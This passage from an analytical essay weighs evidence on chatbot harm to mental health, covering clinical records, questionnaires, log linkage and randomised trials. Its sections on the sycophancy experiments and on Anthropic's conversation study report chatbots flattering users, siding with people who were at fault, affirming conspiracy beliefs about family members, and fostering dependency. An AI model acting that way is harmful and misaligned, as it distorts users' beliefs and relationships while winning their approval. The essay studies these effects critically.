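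The Tennessee study has the same problem. Bergson and colleagues found 28 cases among 215,712 patients who had received mental health care, or 0.013%. They write that this "converges with" OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The two figures aren't comparable, because the Tennessee study counted only patients whose notes, written over more than three years, linked a chatbot to a worse illness, while OpenAI counted users with possible signs of illness whatever the cause. The Danish figure is also 0.07%, but its match with OpenAI's estimate is equally meaningless.

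A keyword search can pick up patients who believe, for example, that an AI is controlling their thoughts but who have never used a chatbot. Bergson and colleagues found another 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and put them in a separate group. However, "no recorded use" may only mean that nobody asked, so some of these patients may belong with the first 28.

Uneven questioning could also explain the study's main finding. Among patients whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened their psychosis, 61% were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of those who had used chatbots harmlessly. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people early in a psychotic illness may be especially vulnerable. That is plausible, but doctors meeting a patient for the first time take a fuller history and look harder for a trigger. They would find more chatbot use in first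 episodes even if it were equally common, and equally harmful, in later ones.

### Why notes miss so much

Many patients don't mention chatbots unless someone asks. In a US survey of young people, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, about one in five had sought mental health advice from a chatbot, and 63.3% of those had told nobody. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* surveyed first-year psychology students. Of the 42 who had used a chatbot for their mental health and had also been in therapy, 35 had not told their therapist. However, half of the 42 had finished treatment, and some of them may have started using a chatbot only afterwards.

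Clinicians are becoming more aware of the subject. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reports that 77% of US psychologists in a recent survey said their patients were using AI. As awareness grows, staff will ask more often and write more down, so the number of notes will rise even if chatbots do no more harm than before. Notes mentioning chatbots did become more frequent during the Danish study, and in Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff. He still thinks the study found "only the tip of the iceberg".

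He is very likely right about unrecorded use. It is less certain that as much harm goes unrecorded, because staff are more likely to hear about a chatbot when something has gone wrong, and most of the unrecorded users may have been fine. Comparing how fast notes about harmful and harmless use increased would help a little. If staff had simply become more willing to mention chatbots, notes about recipes and homework should have increased as fast as notes about delusions. But headlines about "AI psychosis" could make staff look for harm, so even a faster rise in notes about harm wouldn't prove that harm itself had increased.

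The mental health trust South London and Maudsley has registered a similar search of its anonymised records, including a closer review of patients with psychosis. The search will show whether the Danish pattern appears elsewhere, but it will depend as much as the Danish one on what staff happened to ask.

### Asking every patient

Routine questions remove much of this problem. Over six months, the German clinic included them in its forms for new patients, and 812 of 1,048 answered the main one. Clinicians then interviewed and diagnosed the patients as usual. About 31% of the chatbot users had an eating disorder, compared with 21% of the other patients. But the users were nine years younger on average, and the difference disappeared after Diel and colleagues adjusted for age and other characteristics.

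Of the 197 users who answered the clinic's questions about crises, 121 had turned to a chatbot in what they considered a personal crisis, and 82 of those found it unhelpful. That is a high proportion, but "unhelpful" is a weaker complaint than "harmful", and it could describe a reply that only told the person to call a helpline. The study also provides little evidence about delusions, because only five of the 812 patients had a psychotic disorder.

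A much smaller audit in Nigeria, *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort*, did ask about distress. Two clinicians added questions about AI to routine interviews with 28 patients. Seven reported distress over conversations with chatbots, and three said their suicidal thoughts had got worse after a chatbot seemed to reject or invalidate them. The sample is too small to generalise from, and the link to the chatbot was still the patients' own judgement. The results do suggest that asking brings out complaints that would otherwise stay hidden. The three patients also described a different harm from the flattery that dominates press coverage. A chatbot that rightly declines to act as a therapist could leave someone feeling rejected, so here too a reviewer would need the conversation log to judge whether the chatbot was at fault.

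Researchers have begun to develop tools for asking patients about their AI use. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* suggests that clinicians cover why a patient uses AI, how attached they are to it, their grasp of reality, any risks and the effect on their daily life. If clinicians recorded the answers for every patient, whether or not anything had gone wrong, researchers would have the total they now lack for calculating how often patients who use AI are harmed.

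### Questionnaires, interviews and hard outcomes

Researchers often describe users as "depressed" based on a questionnaire, which is also a self-report. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, gave 20,847 people the PHQ-9, which asks how often they have had each of nine symptoms in the past two weeks. A score of 10 or more out of 27 indicates at least moderate symptoms. Among people who used AI every day, 32.0% reached that score, compared with 25.9% of the rest.

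Questionnaires like the PHQ-9 have a clear advantage over harm reports. The PHQ-9 doesn't mention AI, so respondents describe their symptoms without having to say what caused them. Their answers therefore don't establish the cause, as Perlis and colleagues acknowledge.

A high questionnaire score is also not a diagnosis. Structured diagnostic interviews, in which a trained interviewer works through fixed criteria, take far more time, and researchers often use questionnaires instead. *Comparison of depression prevalence estimates in meta-analyses based on screening tools* (Levis, Yan and colleagues, 2019) examined 69 reviews that had pooled studies of how common depression is. The average estimate was 31% in reviews based on questionnaires and 17% in those based on diagnostic interviews.

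As with rare harms in a survey, false positives can explain the excess. The PHQ-9 picks out about 78% of people with depression and correctly clears 87% of those without it. If 10% of a group are depressed, then:

share above the cutoff = 0.10 × 0.78 + 0.90 × 0.13 ≈ 20%

If 15% are depressed, the share above the cutoff rises to only 23%. A questionnaire can therefore overstate how common depression is and understate a real difference between two groups. In this example, a true increase of one half would appear as an increase of about one sixth, assuming the questionnaire is equally accurate in both groups. If heavy AI users were more willing to admit to symptoms, the questionnaire could show a difference in depression where none existed.

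The scoring rule also matters. *Current major depressive syndrome measured with the Patient Health Questionnaire-9* reports a survey of 4,483 German adults in which researchers scored the PHQ-9 with a diagnostic rule instead of a simple cutoff. Scored this way, the questionnaire identified depression in 2.7% of participants, compared with 3.9% for a diagnostic interview. Only about half of the people it identified also met the interview's criteria, and Cohen's kappa was 0.43. Two studies of chatbot users using different methods could therefore report similar rates of depression but identify largely different people.

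Interviewers rely on what people tell them, whereas hospital admissions and deaths depend much less on anyone's account. Admissions do also depend on how many beds are free and whether relatives insist. These outcomes are the most trustworthy evidence that something serious happened, but they contain no information about chatbots. HealthDay's *Incidence of psychotic disorders higher in more recent birth cohorts* describes an Ontario study in which people born between 2000 and 2004 were about twice as likely to have a diagnosed psychotic disorder by age 20 as those born between 1975 and 1979. The researchers don't know what caused the rise, and about half of the younger group had turned 20 before ChatGPT came out. Since psychosis was already becoming more common, a further increase after 2022 wouldn't show that chatbots were responsible.

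### Linking records to logs

Researchers need both the clinical record and the chat log for the same person. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2026) has announced a study with Stanford that will compare the chat logs of patients who have mental illness with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. One aim is to find signs in the logs that someone is in crisis. Dates from both sources could also help establish whether the illness or the heavy chatbot use came first.

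In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin (2026) proposes a more permanent system in which clinicians would send in brief reports of suspected chatbot-related episodes and invite the patients to donate their transcripts. Researchers would link these to later admissions, changes of medication, self-harm and use of mental health law. Morrin argues that transcripts alone aren't enough because two people can write similar things in very different states of mind, and the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least.

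This would be a great improvement on isolated case reports, but if it started only when a clinician suspected a chatbot, it would miss patients whose doctors never thought to ask and collect few logs from users who stayed well. The most informative study would put the same neutral questions to every new patient, as the German clinic did. It would then ask all the users for their logs, including those with no complaint, and have the people making each judgement work independently.

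| Who judges | What they see | What they don't see | What they decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic interviewer | The patient and earlier medical records | The log and the patient's answers about chatbots | Whether the patient is ill, and since when |
| Log reader | The log | The diagnosis and the patient's explanation | Whether the chatbot broke a standard |
| Claim checker | The log and a list of what the patient says the chatbot wrote | The diagnosis | Whether the log supports each claim |

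The separation would never be perfect. A patient who believes that ChatGPT is alive will probably tell the interviewer so. Users also explain their illness to the chatbot, as Brooks did, and someone would have to remove those passages before the log reader saw them. Some separation is still needed, because a reader who knows that a patient was hospitalized will find the same chatbot reply more sinister.

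The study would have to be large, and several hospitals would probably have to take part. Of 10,000 new patients, perhaps 3,000 would have used a chatbot for their mental health. If 21% of them shared their logs, as in the Character.AI survey, researchers would have logs from 630 people. If 3% of those people reported harm, which is a guess, there would be about 19 such logs, the same number as in the Stanford study. Unlike that study, this one would also have about 600 others to compare them with, including any in which the chatbot had behaved just as badly but the patient had not complained.

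Researchers should ask for consent at the first visit and renew it later. If they wait until something goes wrong, some patients will be too ill to agree, and the study will miss many of the worst cases.

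## Reports compared with behaviour and randomised trials

Together, a clinical record and a chat log can confirm that a user fell ill after a bad reply, but they can't show what would have happened with a better one. A randomised trial can estimate this for a group. It can also detect harm that users don't notice and so don't report.

### What random assignment can detect

Suppose researchers toss a coin for each of 1,000 people to decide whether that person uses a flattering or a blunt chatbot for a month. The two groups will be alike on average in age, health and family history, and in ways nobody thought to measure. If they differ afterwards by more than chance can explain, the choice of chatbot caused the difference.

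average effect = average outcome with the flattering chatbot − average outcome with the blunt one

Nobody has to judge what caused what. A participant can blame her low mood on her job or the weather without affecting the estimate.

However, an average can easily hide rare, severe harm. Suppose the flattering chatbot lowers the wellbeing of 1% of its users by 40 points on a 100-point scale and doesn't affect the rest. The average falls by only 0.4 points. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25 points, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 1.6 points, so the trial would probably not detect the severe harm to five people. If the chatbot also cheered up a few dozen others, the average could rise.

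Counting severe cases separately helps only if the trial includes enough of them. If a chatbot's flattery put 1 in 10,000 users in hospital, a trial with 500 users of a flattering chatbot would have about a 1 in 20 chance of including such a case. Researchers are also most reluctant to recruit the people at greatest risk.

Many trials still rely on what participants say. A loneliness questionnaire, for example, collects first-hand reports, whereas account data on time spent, apologies after a quarrel and visits to a doctor are evidence of behaviour. Comparing two groups cancels out errors that are equally large in both, but not errors the chatbot causes. If flattery makes people worse at recognising their problems, they could report fewer problems while their lives get worse.

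### Flattery and apologies

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether flattery affects how people handle a dispute. In two of their three experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where readers vote on whether the writer behaved badly. The researchers used only disputes in which readers had blamed the writer. Participants then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what "they" had done. In the third, people discussed a real past dispute of their own for eight rounds with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

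The table shows how answers in the sycophantic group differed from those in the other group.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral writing style | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
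| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In the live chat, willingness to make amends fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale. All these answers describe intentions, and people often fail to do what they intend. The closest thing to behaviour was a letter to the other person. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of participants in the non-sycophantic condition apologised or admitted fault in their letters, compared with 50% in the sycophantic condition.

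Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, were more willing to use it again, and often described such chatbots as "objective" or "fair". If surveyed, very few of them would probably have said the chatbot had harmed them. Each person saw only one kind of reply, so they had no easy way to notice the effect. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't reduce its influence.

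The experiments had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval, so the experiments compared approving replies with disapproving ones. The results can't show whether approving replies made people less willing to apologise than before, or disapproving replies made them more willing. So a participant who said "it only told me what I already thought" might have been right.

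It is also unclear who was at fault in the real conflicts. Participants chose conflicts that resembled disputes in which Reddit readers had blamed the writer, but some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. In a preprint of the same paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they focused on fairly minor conflicts to limit distress, so the effect on a marriage in serious trouble could be larger or smaller.

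The sycophantic chatbot in the live chat approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. When the researchers gave 11 such models 2,000 disputes in which readers had blamed the writer, the models sided with the writer in 51% on average. Many people may therefore be exposed to a small effect that none of them would report.

*LLMs as Oracles*, which found that users underestimated how often they let a chatbot decide for them, also provides some evidence about behaviour over a longer period. In a separate study, Cheng and colleagues analysed 95,000 messages from 1,015 people. Those who had used a sycophantic or biased model asked for judgements and decisions more often than other participants. This is a change in what people did rather than in what they said they would do, but it doesn't establish that they were worse off.

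### Approval of risky conversations

Real conversations can show whether users notice a chatbot's harmful influence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They used a language model to rate whether each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, or lead them to accept value judgements that were not their own or act against their values. In one pattern, Claude agreed with users that family members or government agencies were conspiring against them. In another, it wrote messages to romantic partners that users appeared to send unchanged.

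Anthropic reported a severe risk of distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, of distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100 and of distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. These are rates of risk, and many of the users may not have been harmed. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point about doctors, who have great power over what patients believe and do but usually use it well.

They also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of distorted beliefs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations and of distorted actions in about 1 in 5,600. The true rates are probably higher, since a user who regrets sending a message may never tell the chatbot. But labelling errors could make these figures too high or too low. The model's risk ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which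 is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

The researchers analysed more than 500,000 such conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down.

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe risk of any of the three distortions | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had acted against their values or adopted a value judgement that was not their own | Below average |

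The study can't establish that approval falls once people have acted on the advice, as the last row could suggest, because it compares different conversations and doesn't follow the same users over time. Low ratings were also to be expected, since the signs used to identify distorted actions and value judgements often included regret. Someone who sent Claude's message and lost a friend without realising why would probably not have been counted.

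The middle row shows that people can act on bad advice and still approve of it. Some users who had adopted false beliefs ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, yet conversations of this kind still received unusually good ratings. Approval seems to fall when people realise that something has gone wrong, which may be long after they act, or never. Delusions can also keep people from reporting harm, because they don't realise that anything is wrong.

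Users chose whether to give these ratings, and Anthropic notes that they are more likely to rate conversations that were especially good or bad. The study also found some harm reports that users made to the chatbot itself, such as "you made me do stupid things", which regulators and support groups are unlikely to see. A developer could search for such messages to find complaints that people never make anywhere else.

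### The OpenAI and MIT studies

Phang and colleagues received survey answers from 4,076 ChatGPT users, including 1,743 very heavy users of its voice mode. The heavy users' answers about reliance and friendship differed only slightly from those of ordinary voice users, but the two groups' conversations differed more. Some emotional behaviours, such as the chatbot calling the user by a pet name, appeared more than twice as often among the heavy users.

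Heavy users may not realise how unusual their conversations are, because they don't see anyone else's. But the mismatch between the survey answers and the conversations is weak evidence that the answers were wrong, because someone can enjoy being called "honey" without considering ChatGPT a friend. The survey also covered only people who chose to answer a pop-up on the website, while the conversation analysis included people who had not answered it.

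Emotional conversations were also concentrated among a few people. For most kinds of emotional behaviour, most of the heavy users showed the behaviour in almost none of their conversations, while a few showed it in more than half. Averaging across all users could easily hide any harm to those few.

The four-week trial with the MIT Media Lab allowed a stronger test of cause and effect. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the 981 people who completed it. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of nine combinations of format (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or a free choice). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning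 compulsive use that harms other parts of life.

By the end, participants overall were slightly less lonely but spent slightly less time with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year might explain both changes. Comparing the assigned groups with each other avoids this uncertainty. The table shows the main estimates, with negative numbers meaning less of the problem being measured.

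| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |

If these estimates are in scale points, the largest is about a tenth of a point on a scale from 1 to 5. They are also less reliable than they look, because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for how long each person used the chatbot, which the assigned condition affected. Participants averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. At six minutes a day, for example, the adjustment compares typical users of the engaging voice with unusually keen users of text. If keen users tend to become more dependent, this could make text look worse than voice even if both had the same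 effect. Comparing the groups without adjusting for time would preserve the benefit of random assignment.

Usage time is a behavioural outcome. Part of the gap between text and voice may reflect how long it takes to speak, but that can't explain why people spent 11% longer with the engaging voice than with the neutral one. The engaging voice evidently held people's attention better, yet after the adjustment, those who used it reported no more dependence. Spending more time with a chatbot is different from feeling dependent on it, so neither result disproves the other.

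The trial provides much weaker evidence for its most worrying result, which concerns heavy use. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and with less contact with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how far to exceed the five-minute minimum, and an event such as a divorce during the month could make someone both lonelier and keener to chat. Phang and colleagues found that people with less social contact at the start tended to use the chatbot slightly more. They also report a correlation of −0.22 between usage time and change in social contact, so usage time accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change. A heavy user who says ChatGPT made them lonelier may be right, but this result adds little support because anyone interpreting it could make the same mistake about cause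 as the user.

### Four weeks with a warmer chatbot

For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted the internal calculations of Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, to change how strongly it seemed to seek a relationship with the user. The warmer versions showed emotion and interest in the user, while the colder ones were formal and distant. In the trial, more than 2,000 British adults each talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

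The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones. Except for the goodbyes and emotional health, the results are in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the first conversation was | 11 points higher |
| How engaging the twentieth was | 4 points higher |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6 points higher |
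| Mood straight after a conversation | 2.5 points higher |
| Emotional health after four weeks | No detectable difference |
| Choosing to say goodbye | No clear difference |

People felt slightly better after each conversation with a warm chatbot, but their emotional health at the end of the trial was no better than among people who used a cold one. The estimate was precise enough to make a large average benefit or harm unlikely. A user who says "it always cheers me up" could therefore be right about each conversation but wrong to conclude that the chatbot has improved their life.

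All the outcomes in the table are self-reports except the goodbyes, which the researchers added as a check. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them say goodbye to the chatbot or leave immediately. Participants received a fixed payment, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay. Of those who had completed the four weeks, 44% said goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness about the conversations ending than those who left (65.6 points against 35.9). People's reports of attachment therefore helped to predict their behaviour.

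Even so, the warm versions did not clearly lead to more goodbyes than the cold ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest. About 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. Some people may have said goodbye out of politeness or curiosity, so the lack of a clear difference doesn't mean users of the warm versions were wrong to say they felt sadder.

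Participants assigned to discuss emotional matters with the chatbot finished with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss politics. Compared with people in a separate study who had used the chatbot only once, the emotional group did no worse and the politics group did better. The gap may therefore reflect a benefit from discussing politics rather than harm from discussing one's problems, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies, so the comparison is only suggestive. If it is right, a participant in the emotional group could have missed out on a benefit without getting any worse, which few people would ever report.

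In a study by Kirk and colleagues, participants could end any conversation and alert the researchers by pressing a "Report Harm" button. They used it only for technical problems, and 93.2% said they had enjoyed the study. Yet the researchers classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because these people liked the chatbot less over time but became sadder when the week's conversations ended. The researchers estimate that the warm versions of the chatbot produced one more case for every 23 people than the cold versions did.

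The lack of serious reports doesn't mean that participants missed a harm. The classification depended only on the direction of each trend, however slight, and sadness was measured by a single weekly question. Sadness also rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. A button that stops the conversation and calls a researcher seems excessive for mild attachment, and the study found no detectable harm to emotional health. But the lack of serious reports can't rule out rare harm either. If 1 in 670 people would have pressed the button because of serious harm, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the 1,996 people who took part in the conversations would do so.

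### Hidden influence can be small

However, a single conversation can have little lasting effect. Among people who had used the chatbot only once, Kirk and colleagues found no detectable difference a month later between users of the warm and cold versions in their interest in AI companionship or their belief that AI is conscious. After four weeks of regular conversations, the warm versions had raised interest in companionship by about 6 points out of 100 and belief in AI consciousness by about 5.

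The sycophancy experiments measured people's intentions, such as their willingness to apologise, straight after they had read a reply or finished a chat, so they can't show how long the effect lasts.

A user's failure to notice influence is not evidence that the influence was strong. Claims of harm need a measured effect to support them, whether or not the user noticed the harm. Otherwise, every denial of influence could count as further evidence that the chatbot had influenced the user.

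### When a mismatch is an error

A report and a measurement contradict each other only if they concern the same claim, person and period. In many of the apparent contradictions in these studies, at least one of the three differs.

| A user might say | What researchers found | Is the user wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| "It remembered our earlier conversations" | This version had no memory of them | Yes, about what the chatbot could do |
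| "It gave me good advice" | People who received such advice were less willing to apologise | Not about liking it, but possibly about whether it helped |
| "It makes me feel better" | Mood rose after conversations, but emotional health was no better after a month | Only if they mean a lasting benefit |
| "It made me ill" | The average effect was close to zero | Not necessarily, because individuals can differ from the average |
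| "It didn't influence me" | The groups differed after using different chatbots | Some users must be, but the trial can't identify them |

The first row describes a real error. Kirk and colleagues gave half of their participants a chatbot with no memory of earlier conversations. Within that half, people who used the warm versions gave ratings 13 points higher, out of 100, for whether the chatbot seemed to remember them. Its friendliness apparently made them overestimate how much it remembered. A harm report that includes "it knew my whole history" could contain the same mistake, and a reviewer can check that claim against the account's memory settings and the chat log.

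A trial that finds harm on average also can't prove that an individual's report is correct. The estimate of one additional case for every 23 people implies that about 25% of those with a warm chatbot showed signs of dependency, compared with about 21% of those with a cold one. Assuming that the warm versions didn't protect anyone, about five in six of the people who showed signs with a warm chatbot would have done so with a cold one too. If everyone who showed signs with a warm chatbot blamed its warmth, most of them would be wrong, even though the trial had shown that warmth could have this effect. Similarly, people in the statin trial had real symptoms but were mostly wrong to blame the drug.

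The last row is true because the groups would have differed only by chance if nobody in either group had been influenced. If everyone in the live-chat experiment had said that the chatbot hadn't affected their willingness to apologise, some of them would have to be wrong. Those people could have been in either group, because the experiment had no neutral condition.

Researchers could measure how often people miss such changes by asking them how they think they have changed and comparing their answers with how they actually changed. Kirk and colleagues already have data for such a test. They asked participants before and after the four weeks how likely they were to seek companionship from an AI, and at the end they also asked whether participants thought this had changed. Comparing each person's before-and-after answers with the change they reported would show how many had become keener on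 AI companionship without realising it, and how many reported a change that those answers don't support.
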